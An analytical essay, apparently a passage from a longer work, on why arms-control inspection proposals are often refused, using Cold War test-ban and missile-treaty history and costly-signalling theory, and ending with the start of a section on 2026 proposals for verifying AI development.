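Rival governments could save money by limiting their arms while keeping the same balance of power, yet they seldom do. Allowing inspections could remove the fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments hold back because inspectors who can find a secret weapons plant can also learn how to attack the country or out-arm it.

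In their model, government A offers government B a better settlement of their disputes if B does not arm, and withdraws the offer if it catches B arming in secret. A can make an offer that keeps B honest when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects it if it has not yet succeeded. The programme costs *k*. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, *S* is the two governments' combined saving from a deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since a reward larger than *S* would leave A worse off than having no deal.

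If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.1, *G* is 3 and *S* is 0.5, the condition becomes 0.045 + 0.405τ ≥ 0.17, so A needs at least a 31% chance of detecting a secret programme. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites can meet it on their own, B does not have to admit inspectors.

If they cannot, B has to open its territory, and the deal must also be safe for B. The more A learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose A reaches that point when inspection gives it a 20% chance of detecting cheating. Any inspection strict enough to satisfy A would then be unsafe for B, and they could not reach agreement even if both sincerely wanted it. If A reached that point at 50%, any inspection with a detection chance between 31% and 50% would work. (This treats the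 other quantities as fixed, although in the full model inspection changes some of them too.) Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection did not reduce the inspected state's security, some level of it would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

Open societies have refused inspectors for the same reason. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without any inspection, because battleships took years to build and spies and reporters could watch the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain opposed inspection. The Admiralty warned that it might reveal stocks of war material that had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on British promises.

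The side that makes a demand can also misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing UN inspectors. American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and Western governments had drawn a similar conclusion from Soviet refusals during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his own life. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while it was supporting plots to overthrow him.

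In May 1951, two months before Washington adopted the plan for a census of arms, the CIA estimated what each side would learn from one. It concluded that stricter inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, and it recommended keeping inspectors away from technical data. American officials would have had less need for this estimate if they had been certain of a Soviet refusal.

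The strongest Cold War evidence for the trade-off comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet workers built the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American inspectors who opened every canister would have learned a great deal about the permitted missile. Instead, American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage, which was enough to tell the missiles apart. The device made inspections better at detecting cheating without revealing much else, and both governments accepted it.

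But the Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that Western inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think their officers feared embarrassment more than defeat. If they were right, the earlier refusals had partly protected the generals' reputations rather than Soviet security.

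The comparison between two American proposals of the 1960s is less convincing. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspection, and Moscow refused. American officials had privately concluded that they could not check a freeze without inspecting Soviet missile plants, but that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. A few years later satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments agreed in SALT to limit launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites. However, a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into inferiority, and by 1972 it had caught up, so Moscow had a second reason to accept limits it had earlier refused.

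The trade-off explains Soviet refusals better than it explains American demands. Coe and Vaynman concede in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe to accept itself, confident that the Soviets would oppose them and lose the "moral high ground". That is close to the gamesmanship thesis. They also write that Washington rarely needed to study the dangers Soviet inspectors would pose because it expected Moscow to refuse.

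The trade-off also doesn't explain why Washington withdrew the troop ceilings in September 1955, after Moscow had accepted them and offered more inspection. The American military then preferred no treaty, the position called Deadlock, and better-designed inspection would not have changed that. Coe and Vaynman reply to such cases that even believers in American superiority should want a treaty, as the cheapest way to keep that superiority. But the Joint Chiefs of 1955 did not expect a treaty to preserve it.

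### Twenty visits, seven or three

The talks on a nuclear test ban are a good case for examining the trade-off because the dispute narrowed to the number of on-site inspections. Seismographs outside a country can record underground explosions, but in those years seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted teams to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors and look for signs of a test. *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces how the two sides' figures changed. The table combines his account with the American records.

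| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Visits to any unidentified tremor, then to a small fraction of them | None |
| By 1960 | 20 visits a year | 3 a year |
| 1961 | 10 to 20 a year | 3 a year, withdrawn in November |
| Early 1963 | 8, then 7, with a private fallback of 6 | 3 a year again |

The sources disagree about the intermediate American figures. According to *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in The Harvard Crimson, Washington had wanted 10 to 12 visits since 1959, then came down to 10 and finally 7. Krass and the newspaper both give 7 as the last American figure and 3 as the Soviet one. The American figure had certainly fallen sharply by 16 January 1963, when the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko told William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, that Washington had cut its quota in half. Fedorenko concluded that the earlier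 number had had no foundation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

A simple example shows that Fedorenko had a point. Suppose seismographs record 100 unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 3% chance of reaching the test with 3 visits, 7% with 7 visits and 20% with 20 visits. None of these chances looks like much of a deterrent to cheating.

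But inspectors would not choose sites at random. Seismologists could rule out many tremors, for instance because they were too deep or far from any road. If they could reduce the list to the 20 most suspicious tremors and the secret test was among them, inspectors would be more likely to find it. A government developing a new weapon would also usually need several tests, which would give inspectors more chances to find one.

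| Visits a year | One test, sites chosen at random from 100 | One test among the 20 most suspicious | Five tests, sites chosen at random from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 35% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 68% |

If all five tests are among the 20 suspicious tremors, 3 visits have a 60% chance of reaching at least one of them, and 7 visits have a 92% chance. The chance of catching a test is somewhat lower, because inspectors might reach the right place and find nothing. A careful cheat would also try to make its tests look like ordinary earthquakes. If it kept them off the list of 20, inspectors could find them only by using some visits on tremors that didn't look suspicious.

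No seismologist could derive the number 7 from such figures, because the right number depends on how high the risk of being caught must be to deter the Soviet leaders. American officials insisted that the question was technical, but Soviet officials were largely right to insist that it was political. Krass reports a growing body of expert opinion in the United States that 3 visits a year would be enough to deter violations.

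The 7 and the 3 also referred to different kinds of visit. On 25 February 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed no more than two or three "invitational" inspections a year and two or three automatic seismic stations. Kuznetsov also said that national detection systems were entirely sufficient and that on-site inspections were unnecessary. If the Soviet government could decide whether to invite inspectors to a particular site, the percentages in the table would no longer apply, since a government that was cheating would be unlikely to invite them to the right one. So even agreement on a number would have left the main dispute open.

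The security trade-off does not explain the gap between 3 and 7 inspections a year very well. Moscow refused compulsory inspections, saying they would let spies in, but it had accepted a few visits in principle. Four more teams a year examining the sites of tremors could have revealed only a little more about Soviet forces. The trade-off better explains why Moscow wanted to control where the teams went.

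### The Senate and the Joint Chiefs

A president who wanted a test ban had to satisfy the Senate as well as the Soviet negotiators. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority of 34 can defeat one. Senators have no intelligence services of their own and listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition gives doubtful senators a respectable reason to vote no. An American delegation may therefore ask for more inspection than its president thinks necessary, because he expects to need it to get the treaty through the Senate.

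According to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to support a comprehensive treaty and believed the Senate would not approve one without their support. He settled for the treaty of August 1963, which allowed underground tests to continue and so needed no inspectors. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority required.

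Krass saw the same pressure in later talks. During SALT, negotiators constantly had Senator Henry Jackson's concerns in mind. In 1979 Jackson, John Glenn and Howard Baker argued that the second SALT treaty had become hard to verify, because the United States had lost its listening posts in Iran and Soviet engineers were encoding the signals from their missile tests. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Presidents could get around the two-thirds rule by submitting an agreement for simple majorities in both houses, as Nixon did with part of the 1972 SALT package. Jimmy Carter considered this for the second treaty but decided against it because it would look like an evasion.

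If Kennedy asked for 7 visits because he thought the Senate required them, he would have preferred the Soviets to accept. The drop in the American demand from 20 visits to 7 also fits this account, since his negotiators kept moving towards the Soviet figure and stopped at the lowest number they thought senators would accept.

The need for Senate approval explains less about the years before 1958. No disarmament treaty came near a vote in 1946, 1952 or 1955, and senators could influence the terms only through what officials expected them to accept. Truman probably had them in mind when he chose Baruch, whom Congress trusted. But in 1955 the Joint Chiefs objected for their own reasons.

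Miller's account also leaves open whether more inspections would have won the Chiefs over. If they would have opposed a comprehensive ban even with 20 inspections a year, the number mattered much less than the negotiators supposed, and the argument over inspection hid a disagreement about whether the United States should stop testing.

### Verification as cover

Officials who dislike a treaty because they would rather have the weapon can seldom say so in public. They may object instead that the other side might cheat, which sounds reasonable and is often partly true. Krass warned that the historical record does not show how far American concerns about verification came from a wish for lasting agreements and how far they were a convenient way to avoid agreements.

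Krass found the clearest pattern in the American nuclear weapons laboratories. During the test ban talks, scientists such as Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued strongly against a ban and encouraged their laboratories to work out how Moscow might evade one. In 1959 and 1960 this work produced the idea of "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. The physics was sound, and negotiators had to take it seriously. But the laboratories had an interest in further testing, and he noted that a later Livermore scientist, writing for other scientists, argued against a ban without mentioning verification.

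Someone who opposes testing limits for other reasons will find a new objection when seismologists remove the old one. In July 1962 Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, suggested at Geneva airport that better seismic data might make international stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, his superiors told him the same day that the new results had not led to any decision to give up control posts or reduce the number of inspections. They may have wanted time to evaluate the data. The United States did lower the number of inspections it demanded in the following months, so in this case opponents of a ban did not keep the demand from being reduced.

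A Soviet refusal was useful to officials who wanted to end the talks. On 23 June 1960 the heads of the main American agencies discussed an offer to let Soviet scientists look inside the nuclear devices that the United States would explode for seismic research. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, both wanted to break off the test ban negotiations if Moscow turned the offer down. Gates asked whether the record would show that everyone agreed. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, left the decision to Eisenhower but said that an outright rejection "would give us good grounds to break off negotiations", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The offer was a real concession, since it needed a change in American law. McCone had already consulted leaders in Congress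 about the change, so he was prepared for the offer to be accepted as well as refused.

The clearest case concerns MIRVs, the systems that let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Gerard Smith, formerly Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, led the American delegation to the first SALT talks. He later wrote that Nixon had told the delegates "to raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed a ban on MIRVs, and that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept this condition. Miller adds that the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a ban, and that Nixon and Kissinger thought it would take too much to win them over. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for preventing serious discussion of the subject.

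If Smith was right about Nixon's motives, this demand was designed to be refused in the strict sense, so the cover explanation is compatible with the gamesmanship thesis. The two explanations differ in what the proposer wanted from the refusal. The governments Nogee described wanted to win over world opinion, while Nixon, in Smith's account, wanted to keep a weapon and avoid a fight with the Pentagon. Smith was inferring what Nixon knew, though he was well placed to judge how the Soviet delegation would respond.

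Lawrence Finkelstein, a vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment, suspected something like this ten years earlier. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) suggested that governments unwilling to bargain over weapons might prefer to disagree about inspection, which was more abstract and revealed less about their strategic worries. Finkelstein thought the documents, when they came out, might show both Washington and Moscow doing this at various points in the 1950s. The Joint Chiefs' objections of 1955 partly support this.

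Coe and Vaynman group Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) with Krass's work as treating domestic politics as the most important obstacle to arms control. They disagree with both, arguing that domestic quarrels about verification matter only because the security trade-off makes strict inspection dangerous. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether the other side was cheating, a president could give hawks at home all the inspection they asked for, leaving them nothing to object to.

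Their argument fits hawks who fear cheating, but not a laboratory director who wants to go on testing. Nor does it fit the Reagan administration officials who, according to an analysis Krass quotes, said that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable but opposed "the very concept" of one. Perfect inspection would only have forced such people to state their real objection. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of her 2026 book, she argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

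A government can also demand too much inspection because one agency wins an internal argument. In March 1984, while officials were preparing the American draft treaty on chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned sites. Coe and Vaynman quote a memorandum to the head of the CIA reporting that the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed this because they did "not believe the US should table proposals it cannot itself accept". The draft that Vice President Bush presented in April included the broad access anyway. The memorandum does not show whether the Defense officials hoped for a refusal or believed in open inspection.

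Inspection demands are less easily explained as cover for opponents of arms control when those opponents are in charge. According to Krass, the Reagan administration was more united on verification than its predecessors because men who had long taken a hard line on it now ran the negotiations. The administration signed the 1987 missile treaty after Moscow accepted most of the American terms. Disputes among American factions also cannot explain why Moscow refused inspectors for forty years. There is little evidence about similar disputes on the Soviet side, and Krass found only vague hints of them.

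### Clauses kept for trading

Negotiators often ask for more than they need so that they can give some of it up later. At the June 1960 meeting, the same officials also approved a new American programme for general disarmament, which included special zones of inspection. Herter expected some allies to object to the zones but wanted to keep them because the provision "might prove to be a good trading point". He did not say whether he meant to trade it with the allies or with Moscow. The Joint Chiefs had endorsed the programme on the understanding that Washington would resist pressure to change it, so the officials who approved it did not agree about how much of it was for trading.

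Four days later, the American delegate in Geneva was about to present this programme when the Soviet delegation walked out. If the delegation had stayed, it would have faced at least one inspection clause that the American Secretary of State was willing to give up, but that would have looked like a joker from the outside.

The test ban quota is the best example of trading, because negotiators did give most of it away. Washington came down from 20 inspections to 7 and kept 6 as a private fallback, which a negotiator hoping for a refusal would not need. But trading had a drawback, which Fedorenko exposed in January 1963. Each cut suggested to the Soviet side that the previous figure had been padded and that the next one probably was too, which gave Moscow a reason to hold out at 3.

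Haggling does not explain why the two sides failed to meet in the middle. If Krass's fallback figure was a true limit, Washington would accept no fewer than 6 visits. If Khrushchev's memorandum stated a true limit, Moscow would accept no more than 3. Bargaining had brought the figures closer, but if both limits were real, no number would have satisfied both governments.

In July 1963 the negotiators dropped the question of inspections and settled for the limited treaty. According to a second *Editorial Note* from the U.S. State Department, Averell Harriman, who conducted the talks in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate the Chinese communists, with whom he was quarreling, by persuading as many countries as possible to sign. The United States went on testing underground until 1992 and the Soviet Union until 1990.

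## Which signs separate a sincere verification proposal from a posture?

American officials asked for inspectors because they feared cheating, needed votes in the Senate, wanted something to trade, or hoped to keep a weapon. A reader cannot tell these motives apart from the wording of the proposals, because an insincere official could just as easily demand on-site inspection in the same words as a sincere one.

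A bluffer also has good reason to write a plausible text. *Words of War*, a study of wartime diplomacy, draws on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's account of leaders who have already decided to fight and make an offer they expect the enemy to reject. If the offer is plainly outrageous, rejecting it will not look bad. In late October 1948, according to the book, the Israeli delegation at the UN helped write a Security Council resolution urging a negotiated peace, and correctly expected the Arab states to reject it. That expectation could not be learned from the text of the resolution.

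An act helps show whether a government is sincere or bluffing only if one kind of government is more likely to do it than the other. For example, if an observer starts with even odds and both kinds would have written the same clause, reading that clause leaves the odds even.

*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining and finds that statements that carry no direct penalty for bluffing can greatly change other states' beliefs when a dispute covers two issues, but not when it covers only one. Disarmament talks usually cover several. But the states in the model make threats because they want the other side to give way, while a state that proposes inspections for propaganda wants the other side to refuse.

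American labour law judges good faith by conduct. *Words of War* notes that employers and unions may not refuse to meet at reasonable times, withhold relevant information, create an impasse over irrelevant topics or refuse to sign a completed agreement. Governments negotiate under far fewer such rules, so observers have to choose their own signs of good faith.

### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that an insincere proposer would avoid because the losses would be too great. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two ways leaders can send one. They can sink costs by taking a loss up front, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if they fail to follow through, usually because voters at home would punish them. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged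 that this does not hold in every real case, and called that a puzzle.

Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands was about threats, but it applies to disarmament offers too. A government sinks costs when it pays for inspection research before it knows the other side's answer, and ties its hands when it publicly promises to ratify. The table returns to the four governments in the earlier worked example and assumes that nobody will listen to a proposal until the government making it has spent 2.5 on inspection methods. It subtracts that sum from the value of proposing, while staying silent is still worth 0.

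| Proposer | Value at a 10% chance of acceptance | Value at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| Gains either way, prefers refusal | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gains either way, prefers acceptance | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Sincere, and loses face if refused | −2.4 | 0.9 |

At 40%, only the two governments that prefer acceptance still gain by proposing, so the spending identifies them. At 10%, the spending deters the bluffer, but it also deters a sincere government that would lose face, and it fails to deter the government that prefers refusal.

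A government can also tie its hands by publicly promising to carry out a deal. If a bluffer could back out of an accepted deal and lose only 2, its expected gain from proposing would be 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 3 − 5*p*, so it would propose whenever the chance of acceptance was below 60%. If it has promised so publicly that it would lose more by backing out than the 10 it would lose by carrying out the deal, the threshold falls back to 23%. The promise does no harm to a sincere government, which never meant to back out. But below 23% a bluffer can make the same promise and still expect to gain, so public pledges are weak evidence of sincerity in the years when everyone expected Moscow to refuse.

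Real signals are often harder to interpret than those in the model. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that mobilising troops both spends resources up front and makes it harder to back down, and that bluffing becomes possible when a signal does both. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) finds that leaders are seldom punished at home for empty threats, and that authoritarian governments do not interpret the risk of such punishment as the theory assumes. If so, Soviet leaders may not have given much weight to an American president's public promises.

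*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds costs that a government pays in instalments and costs that it can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, a cost usually had to be large to make a signal more credible than a free one, but even small recoverable costs raised credibility. Equipment that is useful only under a treaty is close to a recoverable cost, since only a government that honours its offer gets to use what it bought.

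### Negotiating for side effects

Fred Iklé, who had studied disarmament at the RAND Corporation, explained in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) why governments take part in talks without wanting an agreement. They seek what he called side effects, meaning consequences of the talks unrelated to reaching a deal. A government may want to please its parliament, its allies or neutral states, which often judge it by whether it is negotiating at all. *Words of War* quotes his remark that such governments "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer".

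Delay is another side effect of negotiating. In the early 1970s several NATO governments wanted smaller armies, and Washington feared having to make up the difference. According to *Words of War*, Washington proposed that the two alliances negotiate the cuts together, and both superpowers encouraged talks that they meant to let stall. (The book identifies these talks with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, but the troop talks were a separate negotiation that opened in Vienna in 1973.) NATO largely kept up its military spending throughout. A government that wants delay does not need the other side to refuse, and may prefer that it keep talking.

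But Iklé did not think unacceptable demands were always a sign of bad faith. Kirkus Reviews noted that he wanted the West to bluff more and be less reluctant to set "unacceptable" goals. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, give four reasons why a negotiator who wants a deal might ask for more than it thinks the other side will accept. The negotiator may have misjudged the other side's limit, or may be able to shift that limit by asking. By asking for more, it also gains something to concede and makes its own limit harder to guess. But the other side may decide no agreement is possible and leave.

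### Inspectors at home, and money for methods

One sign of sincerity is whether the proposer would accept the same inspection at home, because a government that expects its proposal to be accepted has to think about foreign inspectors in its own factories and bases. The American demand for inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union failed this test in 1987. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director conceded that only such inspections, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. But he said that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was "not in our own interests". He thought narrower rules were good enough, because the United States would notice if Moscow tested hidden missiles or trained troops to use them.

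A government's willingness to carry out its proposal can also mislead, because the terms may still be unfair. Eisenhower was ready to open every American base to Soviet cameras, which shows that he would have carried out the exchange, but not that it was fair.

Money spent on inspection methods cannot be recovered, so it is some evidence that a proposal was sincere. The best-documented case is the test ban talks, when Washington paid for seismic research and planned nuclear explosions for it. But the weapons laboratories used some of this research to argue that Moscow could evade a ban, and American intelligence would have wanted to detect Soviet tests in any case. Likewise, spending on the U-2 shows that the government wanted aerial pictures, but not that it wanted an Open Skies treaty. Spending is better evidence when the equipment would be useless without an agreement.

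Even a sincere government sometimes funds inspection late. The Defense Department set up an inspection agency only after Moscow had agreed to inspectors in the 1987 treaty, and the agency began with 40 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. By then, Washington had demanded on-site inspection for four decades without a permanent body to carry it out.

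### Ratification and the first step

A president needs the Senate's consent to a treaty, so consulting senators early suggests that he thinks the other side might accept and wants to be ready. In 1960, for example, John McCone spoke to leaders in Congress about showing American nuclear devices to Soviet scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* records that when Reagan sent the 1987 treaty to the Senate, he enclosed an agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain about inspections on their territory. A president who expected the Soviets to refuse would hardly have negotiated with five allies about admitting Soviet inspectors.

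However, a president who would welcome acceptance may still not consult senators if he thinks refusal is almost certain. An official can also consult Congress to collect objections. And consultation can't help us judge Moscow's sincerity, because the Soviet legislature approved whatever the leadership signed.

A proposal is more likely to be sincere if it offers one modest measure that either side can accept without the rest, because it leaves less room for a joker, a clause the other side must reject. Moscow narrowed its proposal in this way on 28 February 1987, when it separated the missile treaty from the dispute over missile defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March. Four days is very little time to write such a treaty, so American officials had probably been working on the text before Moscow's move.

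A small first step can also be lopsided. The arms census of 1951 and the Open Skies flights were modest and could each have been carried out alone, but they would have given Washington most of what it wanted before it reduced any arms. A useful test is how each side would stand if the talks ended after the first step.

### Private approaches and counter-offers

Wanis-St. John's *Back-Channel Negotiation* defines back-channel negotiations as official talks held in secret, either alongside public ones or instead of them. Secrecy removes the bluffer's reward for being refused. In the worked example, a refusal was worth 3 because other countries saw it. If nobody sees it, it is worth nothing, and the bluffer's expected value falls to −10*p*, which is negative whenever there is any chance of acceptance. *Words of War* also treats secrecy as evidence of sincerity. In July 1919, Polish and Soviet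 representatives failed to agree on peace terms but wanted to meet again in secret, using prisoner exchanges as cover. The book concludes that neither side was using the talks for another purpose.

The absence of a private approach is much weaker evidence of bluffing than a private approach is of sincerity. Suppose that 40% of sincere governments and 5% of bluffers make their offer privately first. A private approach then multiplies the odds that the proposer is sincere by 8, but a public one multiplies them by only 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Sincere governments have reasons to begin in public. Pruitt (2008) warns that heavy reliance on secret talks can produce flimsy agreements with too little support, unless negotiators take the time to build a broad coalition. A bluffer can also use a private conversation to confirm that the other side will refuse before making the offer publicly.

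Replying to counter-offers is a useful sign of sincerity because each real concession makes acceptance more likely, which a bluffer does not want. But it is hard to know which concessions are real. Iklé and Leites imagine a dispute over the number of inspections. One side, Blue, would accept as few as 12 or 13 and believes the other side might accept up to 21. If Blue asks for 23, that is what they call a sham demand. Coming down to 22 is a sham concession, because Blue never expected to get either number. Coming down from 20 to 17 is a genuine concession, because Blue gives up something it thought it could get.

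By this definition, the American cut from 20 test ban inspections to 7 may have been partly a sham. Whether it was depends on the highest number American officials thought Moscow might accept, and they may never have settled on one. Iklé and Leites observed that governments often do not estimate the other side's limit, or even know their own.

A refusal to compromise is also hard to interpret. Philip Mosely, a scholar who wrote about negotiating with the Soviets, advised Western delegations to take one clear position and defend it for as long as necessary, because Soviet delegates would not report it home as final until they had attacked it from every side. A sincere negotiator who followed this advice would have held firm much as Baruch did in 1946.

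### What the proposer does as acceptance nears

In the worked example, a bluffer would add conditions or withdraw as acceptance came closer, while a sincere proposer would keep its terms or ease them. This sign is the hardest to fake because the proposer now faces the consequences of having its offer accepted. It can still mislead an observer who notices that the terms have changed but not whether they became stricter or easier.

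*The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, dates Gorbachev's acceptance of a worldwide ban to 22 July 1987. Within weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that Washington was asking for less inspection. Critics saw a retreat from a demand it had made for years, but American officials denied this, arguing that a total ban would be easier to check. The change also made the treaty easier for Moscow to sign, which a bluffer would have avoided. Dewey, meanwhile, was insisting on very strict verification, citing past Soviet violations. If the government had adopted such demands at that stage, it would have been hard to tell whether it distrusted Moscow or had lost interest in the deal.

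Soviet conduct that year was more surprising. The National Security Archive (2019), which published records from both sides, found that most of the proposals for still more intrusive inspection came from Moscow. Washington also kept some of its demands. Its officials had suggested in August that a complete ban would make it unnecessary to watch missile factories, but the treaty kept inspectors at one plant in each country. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the inspections at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah lasted 13 years.

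### Five offers compared

The table applies the seven signs to five offers. For the test ban and the missile treaty, it covers American conduct.

| Sign | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Open Skies, 1955 | Test ban talks, 1958–63 | Khrushchev's disarmament plan, 1959 | Missile treaty, 1981–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the same inspection at home | Partly: the Joint Chiefs disliked it | Yes, for the flights | Yes | Doubtful: full access only after disarmament | Yes, after dropping "anywhere" |
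| Paid to develop methods | No | Unclear: the U-2 had another purpose | Yes | No evidence | Mostly after Moscow accepted |
| Prepared ratification | Partly: Congress trusted Baruch | No evidence | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, after signature |
| Small, separable first step | No | Yes | Yes, from 1959 | Partly: smaller steps listed as alternatives | Yes |
| Went to the other side privately first | Only with an earlier version | No | No, but private talks followed | No | No, but private talks followed |
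| Answered counter-offers | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Partly, then walked out | Partly at first, fully in 1987 |
| Conduct as acceptance neared | Never tested | Never tested | Eased its demand | Never tested | Eased its demand and signed |

The American side of the test ban talks does best on these signs, yet the two governments never agreed on a comprehensive ban in those years. The signs measure whether a proposer wanted its terms accepted, and two sincere governments may still find no terms that both can accept. The missile treaty does poorly on early private contact and on counter-offers before 1987, but it is the only one of the five proposals that led to the treaty first offered.

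The signs are most mixed for Open Skies. Eisenhower was willing to accept inspection at home, take the first step and consider counter-offers, but all three required fairly little sacrifice from an open country that badly wanted aerial photographs of the Soviet Union. They are better evidence that he wanted the flights than that he wanted disarmament.

The Baruch Plan looks less sincere by these signs than its drafting history would suggest. Several of the signs depend on flexibility, so they count against a sincere proposer whose first offer is as far as it can go.

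Khrushchev's plan also scores badly. His troop cuts do not raise the score, because they did not depend on the offer. The low score partly reflects the closed Soviet archives, since a lack of evidence means less when historians have not read a government's military files.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because three of the five offers were never put to the most informative test, and the other signs overlap. A government that offers a small first step will usually find it easier to answer counter-offers too.

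### Hindsight and divided governments

Knowing how a negotiation ended makes its beginning look clearer than it was. Because Reagan signed a treaty in 1987, his 1981 offer now looks sincere, although Weinberger had recommended it believing that Moscow would reject it. If Gorbachev had never come to power, historians would probably cite Weinberger's recommendation as proof of a bluff. The best protection against hindsight is to use evidence from before the proposer knew the answer, and to judge each round of talks separately. *Words of War* illustrates this with the Polish and Soviet negotiators, whose 1919 meeting was sincere. When they met again thirteen months later at Minsk, during the battle for Warsaw, each side made demands it expected the other to reject while it waited to see who would win.

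A sign may also reveal only the wishes of the office that produced it, because a government is, as Iklé and Leites put it, "a collection of individuals and sub-groups with somewhat conflicting interests". In 1955 Stassen was drafting inspection plans while the Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty then available, so an observer would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whose papers he read. The officials who matter most are those who could have blocked the deal after the other side accepted. Their objections in secret papers are better evidence than the delegation's enthusiasm at the table.

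Even the officials who matter may not have fixed preferences. Admiral Turner Joy, who negotiated for the UN side in the Korean armistice talks, complained that nobody should compromise with a man who says that two and two make six. Iklé and Leites replied that people in politics often do compromise, because during the talks they come to accept five as the answer. Officials' views of the zero option may have changed in a similar way between Weinberger's forecast that it would be refused and the 1987 treaty.

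## Are the AI verification proposals of 2025 and 2026 sincere?

We know how the 1981 zero option ended, but nobody yet knows what will come of the proposals for checking AI development. In the second half of 2026, employees of AI companies, their chief executives, and the American and Chinese governments made several proposals that bear on AI verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another keeps an agreed limit on building or using AI systems. Internal papers like those that helped historians judge the proposals of 1952 and 1955 will stay closed for years. Readers therefore have roughly the evidence Nogee had in 1960, the published texts and the proposers' later conduct.

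### Five offers in the proposers' own words

In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) and counted 1,224 signatures. The employees wrote that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of that work. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

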